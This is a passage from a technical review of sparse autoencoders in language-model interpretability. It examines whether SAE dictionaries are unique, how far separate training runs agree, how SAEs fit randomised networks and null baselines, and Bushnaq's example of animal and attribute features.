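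Under one of their two definitions, a feature is recovered if some atom is active on the same inputs as the feature. A tilted "spaniel" atom meets this definition perfectly. The other definition compares directions but allows some error, so a slightly tilted atom meets it too. The results are therefore good evidence that large SAEs can find the levels of a hierarchy, but much weaker evidence that they find the exact directions.

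Training can also distort the general feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that if a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. If both features have strength 1 when present and a tenth of dogs are labradors, the single atom that best fits all the dogs is tilted about 6° towards "labrador". Any SAE too small to have an atom for every breed will have this problem.

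### Features that aren't single directions

All the theorems assume that each feature contributes a multiple of one fixed direction. In earlier work, Engels and four co-authors found the best-known counterexample, circular features in language models including Mistral and Llama. The days of the week lie in order around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months of the year form a similar circle.

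A sparse dictionary can cover a circle with as many atoms as we allow. Place p atoms at equal distances around it and use the nearest one for each point. The largest possible angle between a point and its atom is 180°/p, so the worst error, as a share of the squared length, is

sin²(180°/p).

The error is at most 19% with seven atoms, 7% with twelve and 0.1% with a hundred. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, we can rotate all the atoms by any angle without changing the average error. So neither the number of atoms nor their positions are fixed, and an SAE with spare atoms can always reduce its error a little by adding another to the circle.

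If we allow two active atoms and negative coefficients, any two directions in the plane that aren't parallel reproduce every point on the circle exactly. The number of atoms is now fixed at two, but their directions are undetermined, as with two features that always occur together.

The days of the week are a slightly special case because there are only seven. If every mention of a given day produced exactly the same point, seven atoms would fit perfectly with one active at a time, and no other seven would. An SAE could then find a unique, interpretable atom for each day, but its code would not show how the days are related, such as that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Smooth curves, such as the one that represents a token's position in GPT-2, have no natural number of atoms.

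Curvature makes single atoms non-unique, but a group of atoms can still identify the subspace where a curved feature lies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proves that if a curved feature lies in a low-dimensional subspace and an SAE reconstructs every point on it to within an error λ, the SAE captures the feature to a precision proportional to λ. The theorem has further conditions, and it assumes that orthogonal matching pursuit, not the SAE's own encoder, computes the codes. The idea is that atoms can't reproduce a curve accurately unless together they cover the directions in which it bends. To recover the feature, a researcher has to work out which atoms belong to the group.

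### Changing the network instead

If ordinary networks don't meet the conditions, one response is to build networks that do. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list several such approaches under the heading of interpretability by design, including training with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention.

Feature-sparse training is the most relevant here. Suppose a layer must, during training, write its output as a combination of at most k atoms from a dictionary that the designer fixed in advance. The fit is then exact and k is known. The designer can also choose atoms that don't overlap much, and the spark theorem can guarantee that each activation vector has only one k-sparse code in that dictionary. Hierarchy no longer matters for finding the atoms, since nobody has to infer them from the data. Sparse weights don't guarantee any of the conditions, because they limit the connections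 between neurons rather than the number of features active at once.

Smaller changes can remove a single violation. In DINOv2, a model that processes images in patches, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 96.2% of the variance in the patch activations. Their SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside that direction. Adding registers, which are extra tokens that can hold the model's massive activations, cut the direction's share of the variance to about 4% and nearly closed the gap between the two unexplained fractions. One way of adding registers doesn't require retraining the model.

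Registers make an SAE's score less misleading, but they don't make the remaining activations sparse. A fixed dictionary would make the sparse code exact, but only because the designer imposed it, so success wouldn't show that networks trained in the usual way have an exact sparse code. The atoms also might not be individually meaningful, since the network could still represent "spaniel" with a combination of atoms, or use one atom for several unrelated things.

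## How far do dictionaries trained separately on the same activations agree?

If a network's activations determine a unique sparse dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same atoms. Researchers can test this on real activations without knowing the true directions. Published figures for agreement range from 30% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers count matches and which settings they choose.

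### Matching the atoms

Two runs list their atoms in different orders, so we first have to pair them up. The usual score is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing π:

(1/m) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best one-to-one pairing of atoms. A simpler rule matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two atoms share a neighbour. In practice, the two rules give nearly the same results. Many researchers count a cosine of 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of about 45° between the atoms. This threshold is still far above chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the nearest of 16,384 other random directions.

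After pairing the atoms, we can also compare the codes by their support overlap, which is the number of atoms both codes use divided by the number used by at least one. If each code uses 40 atoms and they share 20, they use 60 distinct atoms in total, so the overlap is 20/60, or a third.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They paired the atoms once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, and counted an atom as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same atom with a cosine of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their atoms on a layer of Llama 3 8B (131,000 atoms per SAE) and 42% on Pythia-160M (32,768 atoms per SAE). Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a typical run's atoms had no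 counterpart in any of the other eight.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion from the same small model in *Position*. Their TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of about 0.80, and they argued that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely report it.

These numbers measure different things. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but also if 77% of the atoms matched perfectly and the rest matched no better than chance. Averaging probably explains only part of the gap, though, because in one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, who found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues used the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), while Paulo and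 Belrose used the output of a single feedforward layer. Song and colleagues also tried many settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. So 0.80 is closer to the best that a small TopK SAE can do than to what a researcher should expect from a large one.

Both teams found that common atoms generally agree better across dictionaries than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' data, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for atoms active on at most 2.4 tokens per million to 0.96 for the most active.

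### ReLU and TopK

The two teams also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even when both had similar numbers of active atoms. Song and colleagues found the opposite.

Most of the other evidence supports Paulo and Belrose. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared several other types of SAE on the same layer. It called an atom stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. In a ReLU SAE with an average of 62 active atoms, 81% of atoms were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In a TopK SAE with 64 active atoms, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable.

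This came with a worse fit, as the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance against 89%. But a good fit doesn't require so many unstable atoms. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each atom, explained 90% of the variance with 4% of its atoms unstable, while a TopK SAE with the same fit had 12%.

The difference probably arises because a penalty on the coefficients breaks the tie described earlier between one well-aligned atom and several partly aligned ones, while a TopK limit doesn't. The opposite result may come from atoms that almost never activate, which were common in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs and lowered the average. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose suggested different rates of dead atoms could explain part of the conflict.

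### Similar atoms, different codes

Similar dictionaries can still give quite different codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* measured how closely the dictionaries agreed and how closely their codes agreed on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model, using 4,096 atoms with 40 active.

| SAE | Pythia: error | Atoms | Supports | DINOv2: error | Atoms | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
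| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

For TopK on Pythia, the atoms match at 0.813, close to Song and colleagues' figure. But a support overlap of 0.398 means two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active atoms. If a researcher explained an activation by listing its active features, over 40% of the list would change after retraining.

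Some of these differences matter little. When negative coefficients are allowed, two runs agree on about 31 of the 40 atoms, and the codes differ by only 21% of their length, so most of the disagreement must involve atoms with small coefficients. For TopK, the codes differ by 49% of their length, which is too much to attribute mostly to atoms with small coefficients.

The last row is the most surprising. On synthetic data, the multistep encoder brought the error close to zero and the agreement close to 1. On real activations it also gave the lowest error, but both the atoms and the supports agreed less. Replacing the trained one-step encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit likewise raised the support overlap sharply on synthetic data but lowered it on real activations. This suggests that one-step encoders agree partly because they are too simple to find other solutions, and that a more flexible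 encoder finds better fits but not always the same one. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement mostly to optimisation, but allows that the dictionaries may be too small. All of these errors are far too large for the paper's near-uniqueness theorem to apply.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Nobody knows the right number of atoms, so we also want to know whether SAEs of different sizes find the same things. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether an SAE's atoms are canonical, by which they meant unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts.

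"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionaries are complete by training SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 atoms on GPT-2 and adding atoms from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding atoms with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Adding atoms with a close counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice, but these atoms could replace their counterparts instead. Some of these atoms resembled several in the smaller dictionary, as we'd expect if the larger SAE had merged features.

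To test whether atoms have parts, the team trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. It broke an atom for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Shi and colleagues report that 2,304 of these smaller parts, used about four at a time, explained 55% of the variance among 49,152 atoms. By the limit from Fletcher and colleagues, a dictionary of that size could capture only about 10% of random directions, so the atoms share a lot of structure. But that doesn't show whether the network uses the atoms or their parts. GPT-2 could have a direction for Einstein that resembles its direction for scientists and still treat Einstein as a single unit.

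Larger SAEs also split atoms. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that became three in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. Splitting can happen even when the data have no finer detail. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

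Absorption is a related fault, in which a general atom stays silent because a specific one has taken over its job. Let "dog" and "spaniel" have directions w₁ and w₂ at right angles, both with strength 1 when present. For any δ between 0 and 1, a dictionary with the atoms

w₁ and w₂ + δw₁

reproduces a spaniel exactly with the coefficients 1 − δ and 1. At δ = 0 the atoms are the true ones. At δ = 1 the "dog" atom is silent on every spaniel. With atoms rescaled to length 1, the sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to about 1.41, so training favours absorption.

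Suppose one run ends at δ = 0 and another at δ = 1. Their "spaniel" atoms have a cosine of 0.707, and their "dog" atoms are identical. In the simplest encoder that produces these codes, the "dog" weights have a cosine of 0.707 and the "spaniel" weights are identical. Paulo and Belrose's rule would therefore count both atoms as shared, even though one run's "dog" atom is active on every spaniel and the other's is active on none.

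Shi and colleagues describe a real case of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. An atom for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but an atom for that word did. Removing the second atom's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. But absorption probably isn't the main cause of disagreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training and fewer active atoms, while disagreement decreases with both.

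### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed improving agreement by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of data points. In practice they used weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres and let each atom deviate slightly from its average. On DINOv2, this raised the average matched cosine from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927, with almost no loss of fit (an R² of 0.893 instead of 0.895).

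Brzozowski and Chung traced most of this improvement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training. When they started the runs from different random atoms, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens from Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest atom in the other run (1 minus the cosine) was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

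They also gave ordinary SAEs the shared starting point. On DINOv2, the distance between matched atoms was 0.068 for ordinary SAEs and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, so the restriction reduced agreement when both methods had the same start. It also lowered accuracy, especially on Pythia, where R² was 0.758, compared with 0.937 for an ordinary SAE.

These experiments used one set of hyperparameters, and the vision data came only from pictures of rabbits, so archetypal SAEs may do better with other settings or data. Agreement between runs isn't a good reason to use the method, but a result from Fel and colleagues that doesn't depend on agreement could be. Their atoms were closer than a TopK SAE's to the directions that image classifiers use to separate classes.

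### Why do the runs disagree?

The first possible explanation is that each run finds just one of many dictionaries that fit the data equally well. This can happen when two features always occur together.

A second explanation is that training stops too early, at a local optimum that depends on the starting weights. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attributed the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss. But ties in the data also produce many optima, so distinguishing the two explanations requires checking whether the optima have different losses.

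Each run might also find a different part of a larger set of features, so both could be correct but incomplete. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had nothing similar.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms in different runs lie in similar subspaces, as we'd expect if different runs represent the same information with different atoms. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while atoms in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

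In GPT-2, though, the subspace of unstable atoms has an effective dimension of at least 450 out of 768, and subspaces that large overlap a lot by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable atoms from their directions, which worked almost as well on other runs. Instability therefore depends on an atom's direction as well as on chance in training.

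The share of unstable atoms in the GPT-2 SAEs fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled atoms from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It fit about as well as an ordinary SAE, so ordinary runs don't seem to be stuck at much worse optima. The extra training made some of the atoms less reproducible, which suggests that unstable atoms help with reconstruction.

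It's harder to rule out that the runs are sampling from a larger, fixed set of features. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts that bigger dictionaries should agree more, because each would cover more of the set, but they agree less. Language may, however, have a very long tail of rare features. The GPT-2 SAEs had about 1,600 unstable atoms each, and each of these reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The set would therefore need to contain at least 32,000 such features, which isn't absurd.

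Exchanging atoms between two runs of the same size could distinguish the explanations. The experiment would add the atoms in run A that have no counterpart in run B to B's dictionary, then recalculate all the codes with the same method and the same k. If the error on new data falls about as much as it would with the same number of newly trained atoms, A had found features that B missed. If the error hardly falls, the added atoms describe information that B already had. The next step would be to replace B's atoms for that information with A's, then train both the original and the modified B further. If the two keep different atoms but reach the same loss, there is no reason in the data to prefer either set. If one reaches a clearly lower loss, the other was at a worse local optimum. Most of these steps could use the stitching method that Leask and colleagues applied to dictionaries of different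 sizes.

Two dictionaries can disagree even when both have closely recovered the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the SAEs had 160 atoms for 80 true features. The best 80 atoms matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because they used their spare atoms differently.

### Agreement on the wrong atoms

High agreement doesn't prove correctness either. Song and colleagues argue that a feature which keeps appearing across runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. That is reasonable if the runs are independent, but often they aren't. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which probably inflated another team's measurements of how well the SAEs' atoms match between layers.

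Independent runs can also contain the same error. If the loss favours absorption, every run may learn a "dog" atom that doesn't activate on spaniels. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest agreement, a form of matrix factorisation called convex NMF, scored 0.933 but explained only 55% of the variance. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time (apart from sign, and as long as no two have equal variance), but it would miss features in superposition because its directions are always at right angles and never outnumber the dimensions.

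## Do sparse dictionaries tell a trained network from a random one?

If SAEs worked on any set of activations, they should work just as well on a network that has learned nothing. In a similar check in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness and should routinely test its findings against randomised networks. Researchers have tested SAEs by randomising the network and by randomising parts of the SAE. The results cast doubt on the usual SAE scores, but much less on the superposition hypothesis.

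### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 atoms per dimension, with 32 active. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions and a control:

- Fully randomised: Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original.
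- Randomised except for embeddings: the same, but the model keeps its trained token vectors.
- Step 0: the model as it was before training began.
- Control: the trained model, but each token enters as a fresh random vector, so a word gets a different vector every time it occurs.

Interpretability was scored automatically. One language model reads texts that activate an atom and describes what the atom responds to. A model is then given the description and texts with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the atom. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

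For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The share of variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions, and often far lower for the control. But in the smallest models, atoms from the randomised versions scored lower than those from the trained versions.

The interpretability score doesn't even reliably distinguish a strong SAE from a weak one. On the billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two atoms per dimension and four active atoms fit the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its atoms got similar interpretability scores.

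Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the networks, which was how widely each atom's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some atoms responded to many tokens while still matching their descriptions well. In the randomised models, most atoms responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer.

### What a random network passes on

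Random networks aren't a good example of structureless data, so these results support the triviality objection less than they appear to. In a fully randomised Pythia model, each of about 50,000 tokens has its own random vector, and every vector that enters the first layer is one of these. A dictionary with one atom per token therefore fits them all exactly, with one atom active at a time. In the largest model, this dictionary would have about 50,000 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. The SAE had 262,144 atoms, enough to include one for every token.

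Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy this structure. If x = Aa, then for any matrix W

Wx = (WA)a,

so the output has the same sparse code in a new dictionary, WA. Attention and nonlinearities complicate this, but tokens evidently survive them. In the randomised versions of the largest model, Heap and colleagues found an atom for "tasks" at layer 24 and one for "lat" at layer 28.

The control removes the repetition by giving no token a consistent vector, while keeping the trained weights and the SAE size. The fit usually gets much worse, so an SAE of this size doesn't fit all inputs well. By the earlier limit for isotropic noise, a dictionary with 262,144 atoms and 32 active in 4,096 dimensions could capture at most about 18% of the variance.

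The existence claim is therefore true even of a random network, because text has one discrete token at each position and the network has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. A good fit to a trained network could partly have the same cause, so on its own it is weak evidence that the atoms are features the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also tested whether random networks create sparse structure of their own. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs fit these data much more sparsely than they fit Gaussian noise. After both data sets passed through a small random network, the difference was slight. When they used word vectors instead, the random network made both the vectors and the matching noise easier to fit.

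A simpler explanation for this may be that random weight matrices stretch some directions more than others. Their outputs then have uneven variance even if the inputs don't, and uneven variance alone makes data easier to fit. The Gaussian controls matched the mean and standard deviation of the inputs, but no control matched the covariance of the outputs.

### Single-token atoms and the scoring pipeline

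Researchers who work on SAEs replied in online discussions that the scoring pipeline produces much of the similarity. Atoms that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random network can score well with only those. The pipeline doesn't give a trained network a higher score for having more abstract atoms.

The evidence in the paper supports this reply. For each of nine sample atoms from the randomised versions of the largest model, the top examples involved just one token. The automatic descriptions don't always show this. One atom responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something.

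Earlier experiments had also shown a difference between trained and random networks. When Bricken and colleagues randomised the weights of their one-layer model in 2023, they found many single-token atoms and couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and line up with words, which needn't be true of a chess concept such as a knight fork.

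*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a comparison of SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained network did significantly better on most tests that use human labels, especially sparse probing, which measures how well a few atoms predict a labelled property of a text. SAEs for the random network did better on a test of whether removing selected atoms disrupts a classifier for one property without affecting classifiers for others. But the classifiers were much less accurate on the random network even before any atoms were removed, so the scores aren't really comparable.

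Explained variance remains a poor way to tell the networks apart. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70M. The paper takes this as a sign that training makes activations better suited to producing language but not more regular. That doesn't follow, because two data sets can be equally easy to fit for different reasons. The paper also gives 6.35% as the most variance that 32 active atoms could explain in 512-dimensional Gaussian data. This limit is much too low, because an SAE picks its atoms separately for each vector. The best four of 4,096 random atoms would already exceed it.

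### Known features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data vector a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of atoms and the correct average number of active atoms, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

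When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

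The data were in superposition by construction, so these failures can't count against the superposition hypothesis. They also don't show that a wrong dictionary fits as well as the right one. The data contained no noise, so the true dictionary could explain 100% of the variance with the same average number of active atoms. The three SAEs explained far less, which suggests a problem with training or with the one-step encoder.

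With 3,200 atoms and 20 active in 100 dimensions, the limit for isotropic noise is 97%, so a score of 71% isn't evidence of any sparse structure, let alone evidence that the dictionary has found the right atoms.

Comparing scores can still be useful. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAE types on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, at two sparsity levels each. Ranking these eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except for one swapped adjacent pair. The best explained 95% of the variance and had an average cosine of 0.83 with the true features, while the worst explained 77% and had an average of 0.31. Korznikov and colleagues stress that several of the SAEs recovered features poorly despite explaining most of the variance.

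### Dictionaries held near random values

For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of the SAE instead. If the standard tests detect learned features, an SAE that can't learn them should do much worse. The first baseline fixes the atoms at random directions and trains only the encoder. The second lets the atoms move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so training can adjust only the atoms and the activation thresholds.

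They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 atoms and 160 active. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five most relevant atoms; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing the code can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

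| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE with atoms kept near random scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. About 30% of atoms still scored above 0.7 when the encoder was fixed at random.

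The paper's summary overstates the results by saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-atom probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, although each comparison used only three training runs.

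"Near random" is also misleading. An atom that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an atom can line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Even if that is right, an atom can align with a feature far better than a random direction would without matching it exactly. Under the strictest limit they tried, a cosine of 0.95, an atom could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

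The more severe baselines are harder to dismiss. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder still learns when to activate them, and probing and interpretability depend mainly on that. When the encoder is fixed, each atom responds to a random projection of the activations, but as Korznikov and colleagues point out, there are 73,728 projections, so for almost any property, some will predict it by chance. This makes single-atom probing weaker evidence that an SAE has found features.

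Causal editing has a different problem: its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the Llama layer, one failed baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. The small gap between the baselines and trained SAEs on editing is therefore very weak evidence about whether SAEs learn features.

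Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs themselves. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that such a control limits what we can conclude from a score but doesn't show whether the network uses overlapping directions.

Trained dictionaries clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to match equivalent terms in different biomedical vocabularies, and compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary that has the same average number of active atoms. On a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary, which did worse than the raw activations. But this random dictionary had no trained encoder, so it was easier to beat than most of Korznikov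 and colleagues' baselines.

### Data that would test the objection

To test the triviality objection directly, we need data that lack sparse features but resemble activations in other ways. Neither a random network nor a random dictionary gives us this direct test. Researchers call such a comparison a null, and different nulls control for different things.

| Null | What it keeps | What a tie with the real SAE would suggest |
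|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian noise | Number of dimensions and vectors | The dictionary's size explains the fit |
| Gaussian noise with matched mean and covariance | Also the uneven variance | Size and uneven variance explain the fit |
| Trained network, fresh random vector for every token | The trained weights | Repeated tokens aren't needed for the fit |
| Random weights, same text | Text and architecture | Training isn't needed for the fit |
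| Random atoms, real activations | Everything about the activations | Learning the atoms adds nothing |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several computational nulls, including partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks randomised. It also lists random rotations of the activations, but these can't test a sparse fit, because rotating the dictionary along with the activations gives the same codes and error.

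Gaussian noise with matched covariance is the most useful null for the objection, but few studies report it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that an SAE with 512 atoms explained between 94% and 98% of the variance in noise matched to a small transformer's 64-dimensional activations. The paper used this as a baseline for how badly an SAE transfers between separately trained copies of a network, so it doesn't settle whether sparse dictionaries can tell a trained network from a random one. It does show that a fit can look excellent when there are no sparse features to find. That isn't surprising in so few dimensions, since 512 atoms with 16 active could capture up to 97% of the variance even in isotropic noise. The same comparison in a layer with thousands of dimensions would be far more informative.

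A researcher can choose the right null and still miss a real difference by using the wrong measure. Deng and colleagues found that the training loss didn't reliably separate sparse data from Gaussian noise, even after they gave the vectors in both data sets the same average length. They also found that the number of active atoms didn't separate sparse data from noise with occasional very long vectors.

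Data that are easier to fit than Gaussian noise may just be clustered. *stefanhex's shortform* describes a weekend experiment that replaced each activation vector with the centre of its nearest cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. With one active atom, a dictionary of 16,000 atoms could explain only about 5% of the variance of isotropic noise in 512 dimensions, so the activations plainly aren't isotropic noise. But repeated tokens or a few dominant directions could produce the same result, and stefanhex didn't count it as evidence for or against SAEs.

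## Does a unique sparse code show which features a network uses?

Suppose a small dictionary fits a layer's activations far better than it fits matched noise, and a theorem guarantees that no other dictionary of that size fits them. The existence claim is then true and informative, but it still doesn't follow that the atoms are the variables the network represents, which is the feature claim, because the theorem's guarantee depends only on the activation vectors.

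If two networks have identical weights up to some layer and different weights after it, they produce the same activations at that layer for every input. Any method applied only to those activations therefore returns the same dictionary for both, even though one network might use the strengths of "blue" and "square" separately while the other uses only their sum. In practice, a network's layers are trained together, so the early layers learn whatever helps the later ones. A good dictionary is therefore some evidence, but not proof, of what the later layers use.

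### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq has described a network in which no dictionary could contain all the variables it uses. The network has 1,000 features for different animals, and their directions all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty other directions span the same subspace and stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a fixed combination of these attribute directions.

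Some of the network's circuits (the parts that carry out particular computations) read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to work out that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies. Let f₁, …, f₁₀₀₀ be the animal directions, with values cᵢ, and let g₁, …, g₅₀ be the attribute directions, with values bⱼ. Then

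x = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ bⱼgⱼ.

A dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, but it can't use all 1,050 values as its coefficients, because each sum already equals x and adding them gives 2x. Halving every coefficient would correct the total but make every value wrong.

For example, suppose the fifty attribute directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the elephant direction contains 1/√50, or about 0.14, of each. For an elephant of strength 1, the halved code gives 0.5 to the elephant atom and about 0.07 to each attribute. A circuit that reads the elephant direction then receives 0.5 from the elephant atom and 0.01 from each of the fifty attributes, for a total of 1. A diagram based on this dictionary would show 51 connections into a circuit that reads only the elephant direction.

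A dictionary of only the animals passes the tests of fit and uniqueness. If each activation vector contains one animal, at varying strength, the 1,000 animal atoms fit exactly with one active at a time. By the limit from Fletcher and colleagues, a dictionary of this size could capture at most about 32% of isotropic noise in 50 dimensions, so an exact fit is surprising. No two animal atoms are parallel, so by Hillar and Sommer's theorem no other dictionary of this size fits. Yet this dictionary contains none of the fifty attributes that some of the circuits use.

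Bushnaq traces the problem to an assumption that people often make without noticing. After assuming that each feature is a single number that a projection of x can approximately recover, they also assume that the activations are the sum of all the features. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread states this second assumption explicitly, describing features as "an overcomplete linear basis" for the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw a similar distinction between linear representation, where the activations are a linear function of the features, and linear accessibility, where a linear decoder can recover the features. All 1,050 values in Bushnaq's network are roughly linearly accessible, but no single linear representation has them all as coefficients.

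### Are only the attributes basic?

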